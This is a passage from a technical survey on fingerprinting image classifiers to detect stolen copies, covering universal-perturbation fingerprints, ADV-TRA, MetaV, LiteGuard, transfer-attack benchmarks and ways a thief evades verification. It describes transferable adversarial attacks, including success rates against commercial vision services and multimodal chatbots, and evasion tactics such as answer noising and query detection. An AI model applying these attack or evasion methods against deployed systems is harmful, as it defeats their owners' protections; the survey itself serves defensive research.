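Peng and colleagues checked this by computing many universal perturbations for each model. They found the principal directions $u_1,\dots,u_r$ of the source model's perturbations and measured how strongly each model's perturbations point along them:

$$a_m(f)=\sum_i \big(v_i^{f}\cdot u_m\big)^2,\qquad \text{inconsistency}(S)=\sum_{m=1}^{r}\big(a_m(S)-a_m(F)\big)^2,$$

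where $F$ is the source model, $S$ the suspect model and $v_i^f$ the $i$-th perturbation of model $f$. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing, the inconsistency of extracted copies was about a third of that of independent models. Peng and colleagues describe the subspaces of independently trained models as independent of one another. That seems too strong, given the evidence of Tramèr and colleagues that such models often have boundaries close together, but the fingerprint only needs copies to be closer than independent models are.

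An owner cannot compute a suspect model's universal perturbations through an API, because the computation needs gradients. The method instead adds the source model's perturbation to $n$ photographs and records the suspect model's confidence scores $s$ before and after:

$$\big[s(x_1),\,s(x_1+v),\;\dots,\;s(x_n),\,s(x_n+v)\big].$$

Suppose the pattern lowers the source model's confidence in "cat" from 0.95 to 0.10 for one photograph. A copy's confidence might fall from 0.93 to 0.25, and an independent model's only from 0.96 to 0.88. The copy has to respond to the pattern much as the source model does over the whole set of photographs, but it need not give the same wrong labels.

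Photographs picked at random might mostly lie near the same part of the decision boundary. Peng and colleagues therefore group the training photographs into $n$ clusters, using k-means on the source model's last-layer representations, and take one from each cluster. The gap between copies and independent models widened as $n$ grew, then levelled off at about $n = 70$. They used $n = 100$.

### Turning the responses into a score

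A separate neural network, the encoder, converts each list of responses into a vector, and the cosine between two vectors gives the similarity of the two models. Peng and colleagues train the encoder by contrastive learning, which pulls the vectors of the source model and its copies together and pushes the vectors of independent models away. To get enough training data, they make 200 versions of each model's fingerprint by replacing the photographs with others from the same clusters.

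The encoder has to be trained on examples of both derived and independent models, and Peng and colleagues used five stand-ins of each kind. The owner still has to train these ten models, though that is far fewer than the 36 networks of Lukas and colleagues. Reusing an encoder might avoid some of this training. When Peng and colleagues applied one to a second Fashion-MNIST model that it had not been trained for, copies of that model had an average similarity of 0.85, and independent models averaged 0.33.

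They tested the method on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, with five architectures for each and between 81 and 241 models per dataset. Its AUCs were 1.0, 1.0 and 0.98, compared with 0.83, 0.75 and 0.61 for IPGuard. On CIFAR-10, extracted copies had an average similarity of about 0.99 whatever their architecture, while the averages for independent models ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. The gap remained when the suspect model returned only its top class, and on Fashion-MNIST it did not depend on how much training data the independent models shared with the source.

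To test whether the universal pattern itself mattered, Peng and colleagues replaced it with a separate adversarial alteration of about the same size for each photograph and kept everything else the same. The similarity scores of copies became less concentrated near 1, and those of independent models less concentrated near 0. So the encoder does not account for all of the gain over IPGuard. They give no AUC for this comparison, so it is hard to tell how much the pattern and the encoder each contribute.

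None of the suspect models had the source model's architecture, so the experiment left out a hard case, an independent network built to the same recipe. Peng and colleagues also report more than 99.99% confidence from only 20 fingerprints, but each fingerprint takes 200 queries, for a total of 4,000. They test whether the suspect model's 20 scores are higher on average than those of independent models. This accounts for variation between fingerprints but not between independent models, so an independent network that happened to be unusually similar to the source could also produce a very confident result.

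Fine-tuning, quantization and moderate pruning of the copies barely affected the similarity scores. After 270 rounds of adversarial training, with 128 adversarial examples in each, the copies were no longer distinguishable from independent models, but their accuracy had fallen by 17 percentage points. Peng and colleagues conclude that a thief has to choose between evading detection and keeping a useful model.

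Later results weaken that conclusion. In *United We Stand, Divided We Fall*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) mixed ordinary photographs into the adversarial training of CIFAR-10 copies, which lowered their accuracy by at most 1.5 points. In the worst case, only 35% of the universal-perturbation fingerprints still matched, fewer than the 41% that matched for independent models with the source model's architecture and training data.

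### Chains of images through several classes

Xu and colleagues combine inputs differently in ADV-TRA, the chain-based method compared with AnaFP, IrisFP and LiteGuard in the tests described earlier. Each fingerprint is an "adversarial trajectory", a series of images that starts from a photograph and moves through the regions of several classes, one after another.

The images come from repeated small steps towards a target class, much as in targeted PGD. With equal steps, a chain might reach the next class almost at once or only after hundreds of images. Xu and colleagues therefore adjust the step sizes so that the $l$-th image is the first that the source model assigns to the target class. Each step is about 0.9 times as long as the one before, so the images lie closer together near the boundary. The chain then continues beyond the boundary with the same step sizes in reverse order, and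 its last image becomes the starting point for the next class.

They used $l=2$, which gives four images per class. If the chain starts from a cat, the first image might still be classified as a cat and the next three as dogs. The chain then moves toward "truck", and so on. With ten classes, the chain has 40 images.

To check a suspect model, the owner computes the mutation rate, the share of images in the chain that the suspect model labels differently from the source model. A chain matches if the rate is below 0.5. For example, if the suspect model disagrees on 12 of 40 images, the mutation rate is 0.3 and the chain matches. The final score is the share of 100 chains that match. A model that guessed randomly among ten classes would disagree on 90% of the images, so the 0.5 threshold is stricter than Xu and colleagues suggest when they equate it with random guessing.

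A chain should remain partly intact when a boundary moves, because images close to the old boundary may change label but those further into each region usually will not. Covering more classes also helps, because two unrelated networks may have similar boundaries between one pair of classes but are less likely to have similar boundaries along a whole chain. Chains that crossed between only two classes did poorly, sometimes worse than universal perturbations. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, detection was nearly perfect once chains covered more than six classes.

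ADV-TRA had an AUC of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.96 on ImageNet, with 50 derived and 50 independent models for each source model. For the hardest type of CIFAR-10 copy, which had gone through adversarial training, 61% of the chains matched, compared with at most 14% for any type of independent model.

Copies made through the API were harder to recognise. Xu and colleagues report these results as F1 scores, which combine the share of copies found with the share of accusations that are correct. On CIFAR-100, ADV-TRA scored 0.90 and 0.93 against two extraction attacks, but 0.67 against a third in which the thief had no data and saw only labels. Universal perturbations scored 0.51 in that case and IPGuard 0.35. ADV-TRA also failed on ImageNet when a copy had 90% of its weights pruned. That copy matched on only 11% of the chains, but it had lost much of its accuracy.

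Checking 100 chains of 40 images takes 4,000 queries, which may be expensive and alert the thief. On CIFAR-100, chains of 20 to 180 images separated the models perfectly, but with 320 images the steps were so small that some chains never crossed a boundary, and the AUC fell to 0.942.

### Results from other researchers

Other researchers obtained much lower scores with both methods. The table gives AUCs for ResNet-type source models.

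| Who ran the test | Dataset | IPGuard | Universal perturbations | ADV-TRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 1.0 | – |
| Xu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 1.0 |
| Geng and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.675 | 0.732 | 0.799 |
| Xu and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| Geng and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 0.654 | 0.761 | 0.806 |
| Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 0.708 | 0.752 | 0.845 |

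The three methods rank in the same order in every row, so combining responses seems to help, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on who chose the suspect models. Part of the drop may come from Geng and colleagues' limit of 200 queries per method, which is enough for one of Peng and colleagues' fingerprints or five chains of 40 images.

The results for adversarial training vary most. Geng and colleagues found an AUC of 0.338 for ADV-TRA against adversarially trained copies of a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18. In the LiteGuard tests, they found 0.869 for the same architecture and dataset. The copies probably received different amounts of adversarial training, so neither number is much use without a description of that training.

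### Training the inputs and the verifier together

Peng and colleagues fix the inputs before training a network to interpret the responses. In *MetaV*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2022) train the inputs and the network together. The inputs are 100 freely adjustable images, and the network, called the verifier, is a small one that takes a suspect model's 100 outputs, joined end to end, and returns the probability $p$ that the model is derived.

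Each training step draws a derived stand-in $D$ and an independent stand-in $I$ at random and adjusts both the images and the verifier's weights to increase

$$\log p(F)+\log p(D)+\log\big(1-p(I)\big),$$

where $F$ is the source model. The sum is largest when the verifier is certain that the source model and its copy are derived and that the other model is not. The gradients pass through the verifier and then through the stand-in models to the pixels, so the images change in whatever way makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

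This procedure doesn't use labels or decision boundaries, so it works for any models that share the same input and output dimensions. These include models that predict a number or generate images, which have no adversarial examples in the usual sense. Pan and colleagues tested it on a classifier of skin lesions, a network that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and a generator of clothing images.

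For the skin classifier, MetaV correctly identified every derived and every independent model among 70 test models using a single threshold. Its ARUC was 0.86, compared with about 0.27 for IPGuard, the best rival. On the other two tasks, MetaV's ARUC was above 0.98. The perfect separation is more informative than the ARUC, which favors MetaV because it is higher when a wider range of thresholds works, and a trained classifier tends to give scores near 0 or 1.

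However, the test models closely resembled the stand-ins. Pan and colleagues made 140 models for each task and randomly assigned half to training and half to testing. Of the 70 derived skin classifiers, 48 were pruned versions of the source model, two at each level of pruning, and only 14 were distilled, so many test models had a very similar counterpart in the training half. The experiment shows that the verifier can recognise new examples of familiar modifications, but it is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

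### Reducing the verifier's tendency to overfit

MetaV has too many values to fit with a small pool. For a 100-class model with CIFAR-sized images, 100 inputs contain 307,200 pixel values. The verifier receives $100\times100$ scores and passes them to 100 hidden units, which adds a million weights. LiteGuard gives each input its own verifier, so each pair has only $3{,}072+100=3{,}172$ values to adjust.

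Yang and colleagues compared the two methods with one trained model in each set and tested them on 91 derived and 100 independent models per task. LiteGuard had a large lead on CIFAR-100. It also had higher AUCs than MetaV on four other tasks: 0.902 versus 0.824 for predicting a protein property, 0.803 versus 0.598 for predicting molecular properties, 0.977 versus 0.783 for generating housing data, and 0.971 versus 0.854 for generating weather records. On the protein task, LiteGuard with one trained model in each set did better than MetaV with ten.

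Adding training snapshots to MetaV's pool improved its results. Replacing its verifier with LiteGuard's also helped, raising its AUC on CIFAR-100 from 0.676 to 0.793. LiteGuard improved steadily as the number of inputs grew, whereas MetaV improved at first and then got worse. An owner can add inputs to a LiteGuard fingerprint without retraining the existing ones.

Yang and colleagues found that letting groups of inputs share a verifier lowered the AUC on CIFAR-100, from 0.936 with separate verifiers to 0.925 with groups of five, 0.906 with groups of ten and 0.853 with groups of 50. In principle, a shared verifier should have an advantage, because it can detect combinations of responses. For example, a copy might give a certain answer to one image only when it gives another answer to a second image. Deeper verifiers did not improve the results either. On the molecular task, going from one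 layer to four lowered the AUC from 0.803 to 0.725.

With few stand-ins, the best way to combine the responses was to score each one separately and average the scores. A shared verifier might do better with many stand-ins, but these tests used the smallest possible pool.

### Whether combining removes the need for transfer

When a fingerprint combines responses to many inputs, no individual input has to produce one particular wrong label on every copy. With universal perturbations, a copy has to react to the same pattern, and with ADV-TRA it has to agree on more than half of each chain. A trained verifier can use any difference in outputs that separates the stand-ins. All of these methods still require unseen copies to share something with the source model that unseen independent models lack, which is conferrability applied to a set of responses instead of a single label.

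An average over many inputs cannot create a difference that the inputs do not have. It can only make an existing difference easier to see, and how much it helps depends on whether the inputs fail together. Consider the matching rates of different independent models on $N$ inputs. If each match has variance $\sigma^2$ across the models, and any two matches have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the matching rate is

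$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}\Big).$$

Suppose independent models match on half of the inputs on average, so that $\sigma=0.5$. If matches on different inputs are uncorrelated, the match rate over 100 inputs has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation is 16.5 points, and using 10,000 inputs reduces it only to 15.8, because the remaining spread comes from differences between the models.

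The ADV-TRA results show such correlation. In the hardest case, adversarially trained copies agreed with the source model on 61% of images. If the matches within a 40-image chain were independent, these copies would match on about 90% of chains, but they matched on 61%. The independent models that were hardest to clear agreed on 29% of images. Under the same assumption, they would match on less than 1% of chains, but they matched on 14%. Neighbouring images in a chain are nearly identical, which is probably why they tend to match or fail together.

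Geng and colleagues found something similar when they varied the design of IrisFP. Its AUC rose as the number of queries grew from 20 to about 200, then barely changed between 200 and 800. With 200 queries for a CIFAR-100 model, 40 groups of five images gave an AUC of 0.916, while ten groups of 20 gave 0.842. Further variants of the same photograph evidently added less than a new photograph did. Very small groups also did worse than groups of five, with 100 groups of two giving an AUC of 0.872.

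Some changes to a copy also affect all the inputs at once. Adversarial training, for example, makes a network less sensitive to small alterations, so adding more altered images does not compensate for it. A universal perturbation adds the same pattern to every image. Xu and colleagues point out that a thief who discovers the pattern can subtract it from incoming images and invalidate the entire fingerprint.

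The choice of inputs therefore matters more than their number. *Boosting the Uniqueness of Neural Networks Fingerprints with Informative Triggers* (Zhang et al., 2025) selects test inputs by marginal mutual information, which measures how much information each input adds to the others. The paper reports that this method makes tracing more accurate and efficient and can be added to any existing fingerprinting method.

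## Predicting transfer to a model that can only be queried

The owner of a source model can compute its gradients, but can usually only query the suspect model. Without the suspect model's gradients, the owner cannot calculate which inputs both models will label the same way. Adjusting the inputs until the suspect model agrees would not prove copying, because with enough attempts an owner could find agreement with any model. The owner therefore has to finish the fingerprint before querying the suspect model, using stand-in models to predict how actual copies and competitors will respond.

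### Scores on stand-ins and on unseen models

Predictions of transfer can be far too optimistic. The Conferrable Ensemble Method searches for images on which 18 derived stand-ins match the source model and 18 independent ones do not. Lukas and colleagues found that these images had nearly perfect conferrability on those 36 models, but averaged 0.49 at best on five derived and five independent models not used in the search.

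Most of the loss came from the independent models. A nearly perfect score means almost every derived stand-in matches and almost no independent one does. On the unseen models, 85% of copies and 42% of independent models matched, which is about 15 points lower and 42 points higher than the rates for the stand-ins. A new copy learns from the same source model as the derived stand-ins did, which probably makes its answers easier to predict. An independent model has no such link to the other independent models, so even if 18 of them label an image differently from the source, the nineteenth may give it the same label as the source.

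The gap is too large to be explained by the small number of stand-ins alone. If an owner picked an image without consulting the stand-ins and then found that none of the 18 independent ones matched on it, the image's true matching rate among such models would be below about 15%, with 95% confidence, because $0.85^{18}\approx 0.05$. The measured rate was 42%. The search had adjusted the pixels to suit those particular networks, so a perfect score on them, like a perfect score on training data, overstates how well the image will do on new models.

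Lukas and colleagues conclude that a larger pool could help. They also found that, with a pixel change of $\epsilon=0.025$, giving the ensemble's output more weight relative to the other two parts of the loss raised the average conferrability on unseen models from 0.40 to 0.49. However, an owner who chooses the weights by their results on the "unseen" models has used those models to make the fingerprint, and needs new ones to test it.

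A careful owner would therefore divide the stand-ins into three groups: one for the search, one for choosing the images and the threshold, and one for a final test. The final group should include architectures and kinds of theft that the other two lack, since a real suspect model may differ from all the stand-ins in these ways.

### What the owner does not know

A suspect model's architecture can affect its matching rate almost as much as whether it is a copy. Lukas and colleagues fingerprinted a ResNet-20 trained on 100 classes of ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet with very small images. Their 14 derived and 15 independent stand-ins covered several architectures. The table gives the matching rates for copies retrained on the source model's labels and for independent models.

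| Architecture | Copy | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 97% | 47% |
| ResNet-56 | 99% | 50% |
| DenseNet | 90% | 47% |
| VGG-19 | 76% | 34% |
| MobileNetV2 | 97% | 61% |

Within each architecture, the copy's match rate was at least 36 percentage points higher than the independent model's. But an owner who doesn't know the architecture needs one threshold for all of them, and only 15 points separate the VGG-19 copy from the independent MobileNetV2. More accurate independent models also tended to match more often, with accuracy ranging from 54% for VGG-19 to 63% for MobileNetV2. Five models are too few to confirm this pattern, but if it holds, the most accurate independent models are the most likely to be mistaken for copies.

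Differences in training data make the owner's task easier. Lukas and colleagues also trained models on CINIC, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs to the CIFAR-10 classes. Copies trained on CINIC matched a CIFAR-10 source model more often than copies trained on CIFAR-10 did, although they were about two points less accurate. Independent models trained on CINIC matched much less often. Independent stand-ins should therefore represent the hardest case, a competitor who used the same data as the owner.

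If all the stand-ins were trained on data other than the owner's, the owner may end up with a fingerprint of the data without noticing. *PATFinger* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) deliberately fingerprints datasets, to find out who has used them without permission. It points out that such a fingerprint cannot tell apart two models trained on the same dataset, which a model fingerprint has to do.

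The owner also has to guess how the thief made the copy. In CIFAR-10 tests by Cao and colleagues, fine-tuned copies gave the same labels as the source model on all of IPGuard's inputs. When Lukas and colleagues trained copies from scratch on the source model's labels, the match rate was only 17.6%, close to the 16.3% for independent models. The owner could not have predicted this from tests on fine-tuned copies.

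Their own fingerprint was vulnerable to other methods. Adversarially trained copies matched on only 15% of inputs, well below the 75% threshold. A thief could also remove the fingerprint by taking a network already trained on ImageNet32 and adapting it to CIFAR-10 with the source model's labels. The adapted network exceeded 80% accuracy after one pass through the data, which may have been too little training to pick up the source model's mistakes. Having some correct labels also helped the thief, but the fingerprint survived when up to half of the labels were correct.

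Finally, a service may resize, compress or clean up an image before classifying it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* includes tests on purifiers, which try to remove adversarial changes from an image. Attacks developed against weak purifiers transferred poorly to stronger ones, even though the classifier was the same. So a wrong guess about preprocessing can make a transfer prediction wrong even when the stand-in has the right classifier.

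### Why an attacker's task is easier

Attackers face a similar problem, since they also make inputs on a model they control for use on one they cannot inspect. But they can try many images and often need only one to work against one target. If each altered image has an independent 6% chance of getting the wanted label, the chance that at least one of 50 works is $1-0.94^{50}$, or about 95%.

An owner can conclude little from a single match. The matching rate has to be high for every kind of copy a thief might make and low for every independent model, including ones that do not exist yet. A copy that matched on 6% of inputs would look like an independent model. An attacker can see at once whether an attack has worked, but an owner who measures a matching rate of 70% must compare it with the rates for known copies and known independent models to judge whether the suspect model is a copy.

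The owner has an advantage over an attacker because a copy is related to the source model, while an attacker's target usually is not. When a targeted attack works on an unrelated commercial model, that model has given the label an owner would count as a match. High targeted success rates in attack studies therefore suggest that fingerprints made the same way could cause false alarms. Untargeted rates are less informative about matching because they count any wrong label.

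### Transfer measured by the size of the change

In attack studies, the source model is the model the attacker used to make the example. A high success rate may reflect only large changes to the images, so Maho and colleagues measure distortion, the root-mean-square change per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255. They compare the transferred attack with one that has full access to the target and one that can only query the target and sees only labels.

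Let $d_{\text{full}}$, $d_{\text{query}}$ and $d_{\text{transfer}}$ be the average distortions that the three attacks need to fool the target. The transfer score is

$$T=\frac{d_{\text{query}}-d_{\text{transfer}}}{d_{\text{query}}-d_{\text{full}}}.$$

Suppose the attack with full access needs an average distortion of 0.2 and the query attack needs 10. A transferred attack that needs a distortion of 4 scores $6/9.8\approx 0.61$. One that needs a distortion of 12 scores about $-0.2$, which means the attacker would have done better to ignore the source model and query the target.

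This happened often in their tests on 48 ImageNet networks, which allowed the query attacks 2,000 queries per image. The three transfer methods had average scores of −0.16, −0.12 and −0.72 when the source was a random network with a different architecture from the target. For one photograph of a tram, the distortion was 6.9 with the best source, 33.3 with a random source and 128.7 with the worst, which is about half the full brightness range. The scores are biased towards transfer, because they are calculated as if the attacker knew exactly how far to move the image in the chosen direction, and a real attacker would need a few queries to find out.

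Similar architecture only partly predicted which networks were good sources. Attacks generally transferred well between networks of the same family, but attacks made on ConViT also transferred exceptionally well to Twins, which has a quite different design. One small network from the PiT family was a good source for every target, while DPN-68b was always a bad one. The best source also depended on the image. For about 40% of images, another source would have worked better than the one that was best overall for the target.

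### Choosing a source with FiT

Maho and colleagues propose a score called FiT for choosing the source $s$ for a target $t$ and an image $x$:

$$\mathrm{FiT}(s,t,x)=\mathrm{ModSim}(s,t)\times\mathrm{TransQ}(s,x).$$

ModSim measures how similar the source and target are. The attacker sends 200 ordinary photographs to the target and compares its predictions with the source's, using a fingerprinting method that works with unaltered images. TransQ measures how well the source's attack on this image transfers to the other models in the attacker's collection. It is the reciprocal of the average distortion needed to fool them. The attacker multiplies the two measures to score each source. A source with a similarity of 0.8 and an average distortion of 20 scores 0.04, while one with a similarity of 0.6 and an average distortion of 10 scores 0.06. The attacker therefore chooses the second source, although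 it is less similar to the target.

For the best of the three attacks, which randomly resizes and pads the image, the average transfer scores were:

| How the attacker chose the source | One source | Three sources together |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| By success rate on the attacker's other models | −0.21 | 0.53 |
| By similarity to the target (ModSim) | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| By distortion on the attacker's other models (TransQ) | 0.38 | 0.62 |
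| By FiT | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| With perfect knowledge | 0.52 | 0.72 |

Choosing a single source by its success rate was worse than choosing at random. Most of the benefit came from distortion on the attacker's own models, and the 200 queries to the target added only a little. Careful selection also mattered more than the number of sources. Against one target, three sources chosen by FiT scored 0.56, while twenty chosen at random scored 0.47.

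The source has to be the model the owner wants to protect, so the owner cannot choose it. But the results for TransQ suggest that a varied set of local models can predict which changes will transfer to an unseen model. An owner could also use ModSim to find the stand-in models most similar to the suspect model and set the threshold from those. The threshold would then depend on the suspect model, so the owner would first have to test the whole procedure on models known to be independent to learn how often it raises false alarms.

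### Targeted and untargeted rates in recent comparisons

Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark of transfer attacks reports untargeted and targeted rates separately. The table shows two of the strongest attacks, both made on a ResNet-50. L2T learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step, and OPS combines transformations with random perturbations.

| Target | L2T, any wrong label | L2T, chosen label | OPS, any wrong label | OPS, chosen label |
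|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95.1% | 80.5% | 98.8% | 19.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 90.7% | 79.4% | 98.7% | 27.3% |
| Vision transformer | 63.2% | 41.5% | 90.6% | 13.0% |
| Adversarially trained network | 48.6% | 0.2% | 60.9% | 45.2% |
| Network behind a diffusion purifier | 42.1% | 2.9% | 88.9% | 39.1% |

OPS would rank above L2T on every target by untargeted rate, but on the ordinary networks L2T produced the chosen label about three to four times as often as OPS. A fingerprint made with L2T would have a serious problem with false alarms, because an unrelated VGG-16 would match it on four inputs out of five. In the 2016 tests by Liu and colleagues, the comparable rate was at most 4%.

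Almost every targeted attack in the benchmark except OPS had a success rate close to zero against the defended networks. The untargeted success rates for these networks can be misleading. The adversarially trained network misclassified about 40% of images under nearly every weak attack, regardless of method. It probably misclassifies many of those images without any attack, and the success rate includes these errors.

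Transfer rates also depend on direction. *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a widely used targeted attack between pairs of networks. When the examples were made on a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 assigned the chosen label to 70% of them, but an Inception-v3 did so for only 9%. When they were made on the Inception-v3, the ResNet-50 assigned the chosen label to 2.4%. For untargeted attacks, *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that examples made on a vision transformer fooled Inception-v3 far more often than the reverse.

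Transfer also depends on how attackers train their own model. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) argues that most benchmarks understate the danger because they use only examples made on undefended models. When the attacker could also choose a defended model, the target's expected loss of accuracy was 3.7 times as large on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 times as large on ImageNet.

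### Transfer to commercial services

Laboratory targets usually share the attacker's list of classes and often the training data. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, made a large early test on services that share neither. They altered 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes, using many combinations of attack and local model, and sent the results to four companies. Their average rates with ResNets as the local models were:

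| Service | Correct label missing | Local model's wrong label returned |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

Like a fingerprint's matching rate, the right-hand column measures how often a service returns the label that the local model gave. Alibaba's figure is higher there than in the other column because the services return several labels, so an answer can include both the correct label and the wrong one. The two columns rank the services differently, so one rate is a poor substitute for the other.

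Mao and colleagues also found that adversarial examples from a more accurate local model did not always transfer better. Starting from a pretrained network raised the local model's accuracy by about 5% and increased the matching rate, but lowered the untargeted rate by nearly two percentage points. They conclude that "similarity" between a local model and its target is hard to define.

They then tried random noise, moving every pixel value up or down by a tenth of the full range and looking for a pattern that fooled their local model. The resulting images no longer received the correct label on 39% of attempts at Google, 37% at Baidu, 25% at Alibaba and 17% at Amazon. On all four, the noise succeeded more often than the average attack. Much apparent untargeted transfer may therefore result from damage to the image rather than a weakness the models share.

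Results from more recent untargeted tests on services vary widely. *DP-TRAE* (2025) reports a 92% success rate against the top three categories returned by Baidu's image service, but it tested only 50 images and allowed the attack a limited number of queries to improve the result. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested models that accept both images and text by asking them whether an altered image and caption matched. One established attack, made on a small open model, fooled the two smallest GPT-4.1 models about 69% of the time, GPT-5 Mini 47% and GPT-5 Nano 33%. The success rate on one version of a service may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on the next.

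Targeted transfer to services has improved considerably. Zeng and colleagues made adversarial examples on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and tested them on four local networks and on Google Cloud Vision. Their "everywhere" scheme divides the image into 16 blocks and, at each step, attacks nine of them along with the whole image, so that traces of the target class appear in any region another network might use.

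| Targeted attack | Average on four local networks | Google Cloud Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 46% | 6% |
| Logit with "everywhere" | 56% | 11% |
| CFM | 65% | 26% |
| CFM with "everywhere" | 71% | 47% |

The local networks ranked the attacks correctly but overstated every success rate, by a factor of about 8 for the weakest attack and 1.5 for the strongest. This gap varies too much to correct for. It is probably also wider than the table suggests, because an attack on Google counted as a success if the target appeared anywhere in the list of labels, and similar classes counted as the same. An owner who used local networks to estimate false alarms might therefore expect too many from such a service.

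The newest tests use chatbots that describe pictures. There is no fixed list of classes, so an attack succeeds if the description is close enough to a chosen target image, which is a looser standard than matching a label. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that an older attack succeeded 28% of the time on GPT-5.4, 35% on Gemini 3 Flash and 51% on Claude Opus 4.6, using the versions of these models that reason before answering.

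By October 2026, a newer method averaged 66.7% across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, according to *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026). It beat the strongest earlier method by 21.5 points on the same 1,000 pairs of images. The gain was about 30 points on each GPT-5.6 model but only 7 on Claude Opus 5, so progress against one company's models does not predict progress against another's.

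### How an API can weaken verification

Even if a copy inherits all the mistakes a fingerprint tests for, its API may not reveal them. When a service returns only a label, the tester can't see changes in confidence that are too small to change that label. This most affects methods that compare full sets of confidence scores, while a method that counts matching labels can still work as designed.

When a service returns several labels, the owner has to decide what counts as a match. In an example from Mao and colleagues, Amazon's service labeled a photograph of a baseball "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. It labeled an image of a handwritten zero "Text", "Number" and "Symbol", but did not name the digit. For each service, Mao and colleagues listed by hand the labels that corresponded to each class. They ignored labels below a minimum confidence,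 which was 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for Baidu and Alibaba, whose services gave many labels low scores. An owner would have to fix such rules before the test and apply them to independent services too, because looser rules produce more matches whether or not a service is a copy.

Input transformations can erase the changes a fingerprint depends on. Resizing averages neighbouring pixels, compression discards fine detail, and purifiers are designed to remove adversarial changes. A copy that would otherwise classify the altered cat as a dog may then classify it as a cat. Independent models often classify it as a cat even without the transformation, so the transformation can lower the copy's matching rate more than theirs. Even saving an image to a file rounds its pixel values, so Wang and colleagues recommend testing attacks on saved files.

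The owner can prepare for this by applying random resizing and compression while making the fingerprint, so that it keeps only the changes that survive them. But attackers use the same technique to make examples transfer to unrelated models, and L2T is a strong version of it. Making the fingerprint tolerate more preprocessing can therefore make it less unique.

A thief can also add noise to the answers. If a service with $C$ classes replaces a share $q$ of its answers with random labels, a matching rate of $\alpha$ becomes

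$$\alpha'=(1-q)\,\alpha+\frac{q}{C}.$$

With $q=0.3$ and ten classes, the rates of 85% and 42% that Lukas and colleagues measured would fall to 62.5% and 32.4%. Their threshold was 63%, so the average copy would just escape detection. The thief's classifier would also become much less accurate, dropping from 89% to 65%. If the service draws new noise for every query, the owner can repeat each query and take the most common answer, but this doesn't help if the service always gives the same wrong label for the same image.

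Noise does less harm to the service if the thief adds it only to suspicious queries. Lukas and colleagues describe a thief who trains a detector for unusual inputs, then rejects those inputs or answers them with random labels. They trained such a detector on ordinary images and several kinds of adversarial example. Its AUC was only 0.67 for pixel changes of up to 0.025, and it became more accurate as the changes grew. Small changes therefore make a fingerprint harder to detect as well as more unique.

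Fingerprint queries are rare, so a weak detector mostly spoils the answers to ordinary requests. If 100 fingerprint queries arrive among a million ordinary requests, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests will spoil 10,000 ordinary answers. Some fingerprints are probably much easier to spot than the altered photographs in this test. Images that look like noise are unlike anything a normal customer sends, and a chain of 40 nearly identical pictures may stand out even if each one looks ordinary. A limit on queries per customer would also rule out methods that need 4,000 queries.

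The owner should count rejected queries separately, since they are neither matches nor mismatches. Suppose a service rejects 60 of 100 inputs and matches on 36 of the other 40. The matching rate is 36% if rejections count as mismatches and 90% if the owner leaves them out. Neither rate is comparable with a threshold set on models that answered every query, because both depend on which inputs the service rejected. The owner would need to send the same 40 inputs to known copies and independent models and set a new threshold from their answers.

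## Making adversarial fingerprints without the source model's gradients

An outside auditor, or a customer of a hosted model, may have to make a fingerprint without access to the source model's weights, but most methods require that access. Lukas and colleagues define Generate as needing white-box access to the source model and its training data, and Godinot and colleagues note that the fingerprinting literature generally assumes both. IPGuard, for example, finds its inputs by gradient descent on the source model. An auditor who can only send queries has to either estimate gradients from the source model's answers or train a stand-in model and use its gradients instead.

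### Estimating a gradient pixel by pixel

If the API returns confidence scores for every class, the auditor can still calculate IPGuard's loss exactly. The loss depends only on differences between logits, which the auditor can compute from the scores using $Z_i-Z_j=\ln(p_i/p_j)$. For the photograph with scores of 0.8 for cat and 0.18 for dog, the difference is $\ln(0.8/0.18)\approx 1.5$, the same as the logit margin.

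The auditor cannot see how the loss changes with each pixel, but can measure it. The method of central differences raises one input value by a small amount $h$, then lowers it by the same amount, and compares the results:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{L(x+h\,e_i)-L(x-h\,e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ changes only the $i$-th input value. Each value takes two queries. A colour image of 32×32 pixels has $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ values, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries. A 224×224 image has 150,528 values and takes 301,056 queries.

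Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used this method to attack classifiers through their scores. They reported that estimating one gradient takes 536,406 queries for the slightly larger images that Inception-v3 accepts, which they considered too many to repeat for hundreds of steps. They therefore updated a few pixels at a time, starting with the most important ones.

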